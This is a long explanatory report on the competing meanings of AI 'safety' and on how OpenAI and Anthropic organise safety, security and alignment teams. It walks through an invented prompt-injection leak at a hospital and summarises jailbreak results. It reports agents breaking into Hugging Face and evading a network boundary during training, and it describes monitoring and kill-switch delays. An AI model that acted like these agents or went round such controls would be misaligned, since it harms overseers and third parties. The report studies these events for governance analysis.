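# What "safety" means inside AI companies, and how the work is divided among teams

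## Four meanings of "safety" at an AI company

Companies that develop large AI models use the word "safety" for at least four jobs. Trust and safety staff write the rules for what customers may do with a product, look for abuse, moderate content and close accounts. Deployment-safety engineers try to make a released product harmless in ordinary or foreseeable use. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Catastrophic-risk staff, who often work in the same department as alignment researchers, assess and reduce the chance that a model contributes to mass harm, through misuse or its own conduct. Weight security staff protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

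These jobs grew up separately, and each brought its own idea of what counts as harm. People who work on AI know that "safety" is ambiguous. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop used it in three ways, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025): for the physical state of a system (a drone does not hit the ceiling), for resistance to adversaries, and for the experience of the people around the system, who may find it unsafe even when it is safe in the other two senses.

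### Where the four kinds of work come from

Trust and safety began in online marketplaces. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer from the field's professional association, dates the term to between 1999 and 2010 and names eBay as an early adopter. "Trust" meant trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe. Early teams dealt with fraud, spam, phishing and trolling, and later teams also wrote policies and built tools to enforce them. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, uses eBay's own documents to give a less flattering account. Pierre Omidyar wanted users to police one another, while Meg Whitman wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace", and the language of trust and safety made central control look like user protection.

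In this tradition, harm is what one person does to another through the service. Teams address it with written policy, automated detection, human review and sanctions against accounts. They can fail by missing abuse or by punishing someone who did nothing wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company tracks wrongful punishments, on the ground that they erode trust.

Deployment safety comes from the safety engineering of nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous machinery. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition from that field: a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines likelihood with severity and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. This definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular use in a particular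 setting. Engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. British nuclear engineers started this practice more than sixty years ago.

A product can fail by this standard while working as designed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can meet the system requirement and violate the safety requirement in the same turn.

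Alignment began in philosophy and later moved into engineering. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable AI might threaten human existence. It then points to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this worry into five technical problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), oversight of more work than humans can check, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from training. Today's methods include training on human preferences, interpretability research into a model's inner workings, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

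Catastrophic-risk teams are concerned with enormous harms, most of which have not happened. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026) summarises OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework as defining "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in economic damage. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires. For these teams, it is a failure if a model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, or reaches a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Khlaaf objects to calling alignment "safety" at all. To her, "do what people intend" is a system requirement, like the lane rule, and a company that treats meeting its own intentions as proof of safety has not asked whom those intentions might hurt.

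Weight security is computer security applied to an unusually valuable file. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe any security problem as an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in, and they list model weights among the assets. The harms are loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what the field most needs. First came a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, fourth came hardware that shields weights even while a model runs, and eighth a tamper-resistant module to hold them. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell related services, as they disclose.)

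Security has a stricter definition of failure than the other meanings of safety. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) uses the textbook definition, in which a security policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. A thief who copies a model's weights has therefore caused a breach, even if the thief never runs the model.

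### Accidents and adversaries

The classic distinction between safety and security is whether anyone meant harm. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, data or conditions, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Both methods protect the message from being changed, but the checksum is meant for accidental changes and the keyed code for deliberate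 ones.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second contrast, in the direction of protection. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile people in the surroundings. The paper also shows why the two groups measure risk differently. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so an engineer can estimate how often they happen and reduce the average. If L is the loss that a model with weights θ causes on input x, safety training looks for the θ that minimises the expected value of L over the inputs that ordinary users send. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so security work minimises the maximum of L over every input an attacker could choose. An attacker who knows what triggers a fault can cause it every time, even if ordinary use triggers it only once in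 a million times.

Two honest teams can test the same safeguard and report opposite results. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse nearly all those that are plainly worded, which is progress on accidents and casual abuse. But Stamos cites a 2025 test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals). Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

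Qi and colleagues argue that risk management needs both the safety and the security view because each group overlooks what the other sees. Their best evidence comes from medical devices. American manufacturers already followed risk-management rules for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. AI developers have shown the same bias. One Meta technical report on its Llama models uses "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of those five refer to attacks on AI. The two ideas are also easy to confuse in international talks because Chinese and Russian each use a single word (*anquan*, *bezopasnost*) for both.

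There is a case for doing both, but they can conflict. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on innocent inputs, and then someone has to choose between better worst-case performance and better average performance.

### Where the line blurs

Misuse is the most obvious case that is hard to classify. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poison intends harm, which makes the request a security matter under the classic distinction. But the system is working, nobody has broken into it, and the victim is a third party, so it is a safety matter if the test is what needs protection. Lin and colleagues divide misuse by intent, counting bad medical advice that a user innocently trusts as a safety matter and a deliberate bypass of a model's filters as a security matter. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, counts malicious use under safety, while *A Safety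 and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, puts misuse under security. Stamos assigns it to trust and safety, and the frontier developers' frameworks treat misuse for biological weapons as a catastrophic risk.

Qi and colleagues distinguish teaching a model to refuse from protecting that refusal against people who try to break it, and this distinction does not depend on the label. A company that wants to stop determined misuse has to staff both tasks. There is still a grey area, because many users attack a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

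A misaligned agent also blurs the line between accident and attack. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or browsing, over many steps.) An agent that hunts for passwords to help it finish a task looks like an intruder to the security staff. Yet no person intends harm, and Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders), so by their definition this is an accident. Treating it as one would be unwise, because a capable agent can search for the weak point just as Eve does, and averages over past behaviour are a poor guide to what it will find. In Gekker and colleagues' agenda, experts put threat models for AI "self-attacks", in which a system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

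Companies have run into this problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found that the agents' behaviour did not fit its incident categories. Developers that invite outsiders to report flaws have had to write rules for sorting safety reports from security ones.

### How broad should "safety" be?

Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They call this "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam used in 2016 for the way concepts such as bullying and trauma come to cover more and more. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of things. In AI, they find that it has added systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder things of the same kind. Safety engineers used to count death, injury and severe psychological damage as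 harms, and AI researchers now also count low mood and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The authors don't call this good or bad, but they list benefits and drawbacks. A broad idea of safety lets risk assessors see harms that interact, and it forces anyone who writes a safety case to say which harms they mean and who bears them. The drawbacks are that the field has split into factions and the word could become useless. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also handling discrimination and workers who lose their jobs. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

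The case for creep depends partly on its baseline, though. Existential risk looks like a late addition if the history begins with safety engineering, but if it begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, existential risk was there from the start and self-driving cars came later. The history of alignment therefore fits a clash between two traditions over one word at least as well as it fits creep. Creep is a much better description of what happened with emotional wellbeing, where engineers had a threshold and later researchers lowered it.

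Stamos, who teaches trust and safety at Stanford, maps the collision. He sorts the people who talk about AI safety into four communities, each with a question:

- alignment: "Will AI kill us?"
- fairness: "Is AI discriminating?"
- trust and safety: "How is AI being misused?"
- AI security: "How can AI be hacked?"

In a separate table, Stamos sorts the problems by who causes the harm: the AI system itself, the system unintentionally (his example is a Waymo car hitting a pedestrian), a human who uses AI as a tool, or nobody in particular, as when widespread adoption displaces workers. This table has a column for ordinary accidents, but his other table lists no community dedicated to them. Stamos also checks the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against these columns. He finds that all three cover existential risk and misuse, but none covers effects on society or operational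 accidents. The frameworks therefore omit deployment safety, which has the longest engineering history of the four meanings.

Governments have also changed what they mean by "safety". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", but its stated scope did, since its earlier account of safety, which Fearnley and Habli quote, had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Alignment remained in scope, and in a ministerial statement ten days later, which Parallel Parliament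 (2025) reproduces, the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. "Security" in the new name covers national security and crime, so it is much broader than computer security.

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees the renaming as an open admission of a change that had already happened. In a paper of November 2026, he argues that frontier safety frameworks are closer to security than to safety for three reasons. First, developers write their own thresholds, just as the owner of a system writes its security policy, whereas safety is judged against the risk that society will tolerate. Second, the frameworks protect the model, much as security often protects the boundary of one component, while safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and institutions. Third, safety work can stop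 when the remaining risk is tolerable, but security against an adaptive opponent has no such stopping point, only criteria that the owner chooses.

The criticism about scope is the best supported. It is consistent with the gap in Stamos's table and with the views of Khlaaf and of Fearnley and Habli, who all insist that safety depends on where a system is used. A capability test on a model cannot show what happens when a hospital connects that model to its inbox.

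Singhal is right that developers set their own standards, but this proves less than Singhal wants. A carmaker that chose its own crash targets, with no regulator, would be judging its own work, but the targets would still be about crashes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". If an outside body took over the thresholds and changed none of them, Singhal's objection would no longer apply, even though every test would be the same. This suggests that the problem is who has authority over the standards, not that companies are confusing safety with security. The objection about stopping points is mostly the same one, since the frameworks do contain stopping points and the complaint is again that the developer chose them.

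The thresholds also measure harms to the outside world, such as thousands of deaths, and the outside world is what safety protects in Qi and colleagues' scheme. Safety engineers can handle such harms with their own tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers write safety cases, works through weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment as two hazardous events in an ordinary safety argument. The classification also depends heavily on how security is defined. A model that deceives its developer counts as a breach under the textbook rule that Singhal adopts, because it has entered an unauthorised state, but as a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' rule, because no person attacked anything. Singhal says that his claim concerns definition and leaves effectiveness open. Taken that way, he has shown that the frameworks are incomplete, self-certified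 safety documents, which is a serious criticism, but not that they are documents of another kind.

### One event, four readings

An invented incident shows how the four meanings differ. A hospital rents a model from an AI company and uses it as an agent to manage appointments. The agent reads the booking inbox, edits the calendar and can open patient records. A stranger forges an email from a partner clinic, asking for the records of everyone on Thursday's list. The agent replies with forty records attached. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them.

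Suppose that in tests the agent obeys one forged request in 200, and that two such requests arrive each week. A deployment-safety engineer expects 2 × 1/200 = 0.01 leaks a week, or about one every two years. The chance per request, 0.005, falls in the band that Khlaaf's sample risk table labels "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. A security engineer looking at the same tests plans for a chance per request close to 1, because an attacker who finds wording that works will send it every time, to every hospital that uses the agent.

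| Team at the AI company | What it would call the event | How it would rate it | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Fraud by an outsider against a customer | Low if it is a single case; high if the same sender is targeting many customers | Detection of the forged message; closure of the stranger's account, if there is one |
| Deployment safety | A foreseeable hazard: the agent can send records on the word of an unverified email | Severe for forty patients, "occasional" in likelihood | Human approval before any record leaves the hospital; a limit on what the agent can open |
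| Alignment and catastrophic-risk safety | An error about whose instructions count, with no sign of a goal of the agent's own | Low, far below any catastrophic threshold; much higher if the agent recognised the forgery or hid the reply | Training to separate the hospital's instructions from text in the inbox |
| Weight security | A breach of the customer's data by prompt injection; the weights are untouched | Outside its remit, unless the company's own agents can fall for the same trick near the weights | Tighter permissions for internal agents; blocks on outgoing data |

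Forty patients have lost their privacy, yet three of the four rows can correctly show a low rating or none. The leak itself counts as the failure only in the deployment-safety row, and an attacker can make that row's likelihood figure worthless. A company that sends the report to one team gets only one of the four assessments. The hospital also plays a part because it decides what the agent can open, and a scheduling agent needs names and times, not medical histories.

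## OpenAI: safety teams split, dissolved and merged, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has changed how it divides these jobs several times since 2023. During 2023 it replaced an ordinary trust and safety division with three teams, divided by how far away the danger was. Safety Systems handled models already in use by customers. Preparedness studied the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most capable ones in development. Superalignment researched how to control future systems far more capable than people.

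This arrangement did not follow the four meanings of safety. Safety Systems handled both misuse by customers and accidents with a product, because both involve released models. Preparedness overlapped with security from the start. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) listed the problems the company had to solve: how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them, how to monitor and protect against dangerous capabilities, and what malicious actors could do with stolen model weights. Preparedness had to work out the damage that could follow if security staff failed to prevent such a theft.

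Dividing safety work by time has a weakness, because a frontier model becomes a product the following year. The work of Safety Systems and Preparedness soon overlapped. According to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, a July 2026 article from the technology site The Next Web, Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems in 2024, and his work also covered model alignment and the Preparedness evaluations.

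### Three teams that ended with their leaders

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so they would not work in isolation. Holmes, a reporter for The Information, thought critics had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under the chief executive, Sam Altman.

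AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, which San Francisco Download's *OpenAI shuts down safety team as AI race intensifies* (2026) describes as a group working on safe and trustworthy AI, ended in February 2026 after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and the other members went to different parts of the company. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the connection was loose at best, because Mission Alignment started about five months after Superalignment closed, when OpenAI had already moved the Superalignment researchers elsewhere.

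All three teams ended when their leaders resigned or changed jobs, which suggests they were organized more around particular people than around permanent functions. A team's closure is therefore weak evidence that its work stopped. Some Superalignment researchers may have continued the same research the following month under another manager.

| Team | Purpose | Leader or reporting line | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
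| Trust and safety | Usage rules, abuse, closing accounts | Dave Willner, until July 2023 | Replaced in 2023 by Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
| Superalignment | Control of future AI far more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Dissolved in May 2024; researchers moved into the research arm |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for artificial general intelligence | Miles Brundage | Ended in October 2024 |
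| Mission Alignment | Safe and trustworthy AI, by one press account | Joshua Achiam | Disbanded in February 2026; members reassigned |
| Safety Systems | Safety of released models; later also alignment and Preparedness evaluations | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke (2024 to July 2026), then Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | Merged with research under one executive in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks of frontier models | Aleksander Madry, until 2024; Dylan Scandinaro, February to July 2026; since then separate leads under Jain | Disputed since August 2026 |
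| Security | Protection of model weights, data and systems | The scaling organisation, reportedly, since March 2026 | Continues |

### Safety moves under research, 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved its safety staff into the research organisation and its security staff into the scaling organisation, which provides the company's computing capacity. If so, the move put the staff who judge what a model might do under different bosses from those who guard its weights.

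The July merger, which Wired first reported from internal memos, went further. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, which also quotes Chen's memo: "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Chen wrote that release cycles had shortened as a result and that the demands on safety kept growing.

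As far as OpenAI has said, Jain is its most senior person whose job is only safety. In August 2026 a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the "interim" used a month earlier. The head of security is harder to identify, since the company's governance documents mention a chief information security officer only by title.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Achiam and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites an Axios report that several senior alignment staff had also left. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too.

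### Is there still a Preparedness team?

Preparedness changed a good deal before anyone disputed whether it existed. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning in 2024. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Altman's announcement listed users' mental health alongside cybersecurity, biology and self-improving systems. Mental health is a deployment-safety problem in this report's terms, so including it in an advertisement for the head of catastrophic risk suggests that OpenAI was using "preparedness" rather loosely. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

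In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects, including biology and cyber, to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW, which had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked first.

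The two sides disagree about whether several leads under a head of safety still make a "team". Neither disputes that different people now lead the work on each subject, and no one claims that the work stopped or that staff lost their jobs. Scandinaro stayed, with a narrower brief on AI that improves itself. OpenAI could settle most of the disagreement by saying who, if anyone, is now head of Preparedness. The spokesperson's statement to TNW did not mention a head of Preparedness.

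TNW's original article, which still appears below the correction, argues that no single team now has a complete view and that a named team used to make the decision when a model reached a dangerous threshold. The first complaint is partly fair, although on OpenAI's account Jain sees all three subjects. The second overstates the old team's authority, because under the company's own rules Preparedness never had the final decision.

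The press accounts missed a different gap, between the subjects that have leads and the risks OpenAI describes to regulators. The three subjects with leads match the three kinds of capability that OpenAI tracks in its safety framework. But a second OpenAI document, written for regulators in May 2026, also covers harmful manipulation (for example, election interference) and loss of control (a model that people cannot reliably direct or shut down). The lead for self-improvement may cover part of loss of control. OpenAI's statement named no lead for manipulation, and the company describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory".

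### Who can say no

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, divides responsibility for safeguards among three groups above the teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different functions, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

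The recommendations depend on two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well, even if the company does not plan to release the model. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, which would require safeguards during its development.

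The board committee has become more powerful since OpenAI created it in May 2024, two weeks after the Superalignment leaders quit. At first it only advised the board. In September 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the company was turning it into an independent oversight committee that could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

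On paper, a safety team at OpenAI can produce evidence and raise an alarm, the advisory group can make recommendations, and only leadership or the board can stop a launch. The committee relies on company leadership to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. If an evaluator's doubts don't reach that briefing, the committee's power to delay a release is of little use.

Staff can go around their managers on whether to tell the public about a model's misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the procedure in September. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI publishes the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer. An employee whom the reviewers overrule can go to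 senior leadership. By November, the Safety Advisory Group was also deciding cases where people disagreed about publication.

### Two plans for incidents

On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remains in force but has a higher threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths.

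The Frontier Governance Framework also describes the two incident response plans OpenAI had just before its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The AI Safety Incident Response Plan covered a broad range of safety incidents, which OpenAI might learn about through automated monitoring or from employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff would decide whether an event qualified, rate its severity, notify the right internal teams and look for the root cause. A separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan covered certain cybersecurity incidents, some of which the company might also have to report. OpenAI published no rule for handling an event that fitted both plans.

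The same document made such an event easy to foresee. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be theft if a person did it. If an agent steals a password to get into a server, the theft meets that definition and is also a security breach. Each plan may well have included a step for calling the other team, and the unpublished texts may specify which team leads, but the public version does not.

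OpenAI classed insider threats under security. Its measures were to screen and train employees and contractors, watch for unusual activity, run models in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) and block outgoing connections by default. The entry defines insiders as people, but the last two measures restrict the model, so in practice the security staff were already treating it as something that might leak data from within.

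The advisory group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the compliance chief, the general counsel and executive leadership can all propose changes to the document. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the European Union. If the Preparedness job is now vacant or gone, the group that can propose changes lost a member within months of the document's publication.

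### From training to release

OpenAI brought the four kinds of work together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company relies on four layers: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring that lets people investigate and intervene. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the document in detail.

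How much each layer matters depends on the model's stage, and OpenAI distinguishes three. In research, staff train and test the model in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. In external deployment, the public can use it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

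OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage. The company uses sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary to keep models off the internet, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. In the second stage, the model needs broad access to be useful, so isolation offers less protection. Before that stage, staff test whether the model tries to bypass restrictions, and they replay records of real coding work to see how it behaves. They also install the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that will apply to customers.

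Deliberate misuse happens on a much larger scale when outside customers use the models, so OpenAI adds more evaluations, outside testing for the most capable models, and investigations after the fact. Investigators can link activity across several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do. This is traditional trust and safety work, except that the investigators look for misaligned models as well as abusive users.

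The clearest change in how the company can act is a central system for stopping work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to all research jobs in which a model produces output, whether for training, evaluation or data processing, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does this in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function, and the models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

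But the 35 seconds only covers the time from decision to halt, and deciding can take far longer. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. In August OpenAI had told its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This alert may have ranked lower. Either way, nearly all the delay came from people deciding what to do, so a faster switch would not have fixed it.

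OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes that structured safety documentation be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats a full safety case, of the kind nuclear engineers write, as a distant goal.

### Should safety staff work inside research?

Mark Chen justified the July merger by arguing that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* presents this as a statement to Wired, and TNW as part of the memo to staff.) The events of 2026 make his argument stronger than it would have been in 2023. A veto over launches can't stop a model from causing harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July during an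 internal cybersecurity evaluation. Safeguards against that have to be built into training and testing, and they use a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A separate safety team would have to ask for that computing power, which an executive in charge of research can allocate directly.

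TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them.

Critics of the merger worry that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Chen's own memo gives this worry some support, since the same managers must now keep up with faster training and decide when to slow it down. Glaese or Chen can settle a disagreement between a safety lead and a research lead without the Safety Advisory Group hearing of it. The merger didn't change who has the formal power to delay a product, but it did change who supervises, promotes and assigns the people whose evidence informs that decision.

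Jan Leike told the Financial Times in August 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, much the same complaint he made in 2024. He moved to Anthropic, a competitor, after leaving OpenAI, but his 2024 complaint came from experience inside the company. Superalignment was a research team, and one of its leaders was the company's chief scientist. It had about as much early access to research as a safety team could ask for, plus a public pledge of computing power, and Leike still thought it was losing out to products. His account counts against the idea that being close to research gives safety staff influence, but it does not show that a separate reporting line would have helped.

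According to an October 2026 report by Digital Market Reports, David Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

The company can point to examples of slowing down. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold. The next month Kai Chen, a research lead on the alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed. So research staff could raise such concerns in public, and the merged organisation could accept a costly delay. But the August pause followed a break-in that had already embarrassed the company, and OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause. A delay that safety staff won before anything had gone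 wrong would be much better evidence that the new structure works.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all safety staff alike. Those who train a model to behave, or build its sandbox, have to work closely with researchers, but those who judge whether the result is good enough don't, and they most need to be able to give an unwelcome answer. Both groups have reported to Glaese since July 2026.

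On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

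## Anthropic: separate teams for safeguards, alignment and security

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its safety work by the source of the danger. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals the company has maintained since February 2026, has four streams. Security deals with thieves and saboteurs, safeguards with people who use the models to do harm, and alignment with harm that a model causes by itself. Policy covers Anthropic's proposals to governments. This division is closer to the four meanings of "safety" than OpenAI's 2023 split, although ordinary product accidents still have no stream of their own.

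The goals do not bind the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework in force since 8 July, describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". Earlier versions were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason is that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

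The published goals don't name the teams responsible, so the teams in this table come from job listings, blog posts and older plans.

| Stream | Aim | Teams | A dated goal | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of models | Security | Prototype a highly secure research environment, and a check on which weights produced an output, by 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
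| Safeguards | Prevent dangerous use, through products and inside Anthropic | Safeguards, including a research team | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together, by 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Alignment | Keep models from causing harm on their own, and in line with Claude's Constitution | Alignment Science; Alignment Stress-Testing | Check training data and models against the Constitution, by 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

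The safeguards result is the most convincing, because Anthropic had set a test that it could fail. The company pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and abandoned goals, describes how staff built an automated attacker and ran it on eight questions from the bounty programme against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. The result is also slightly alarming, since an attacker with a similar system could presumably find the same holes just as fast.

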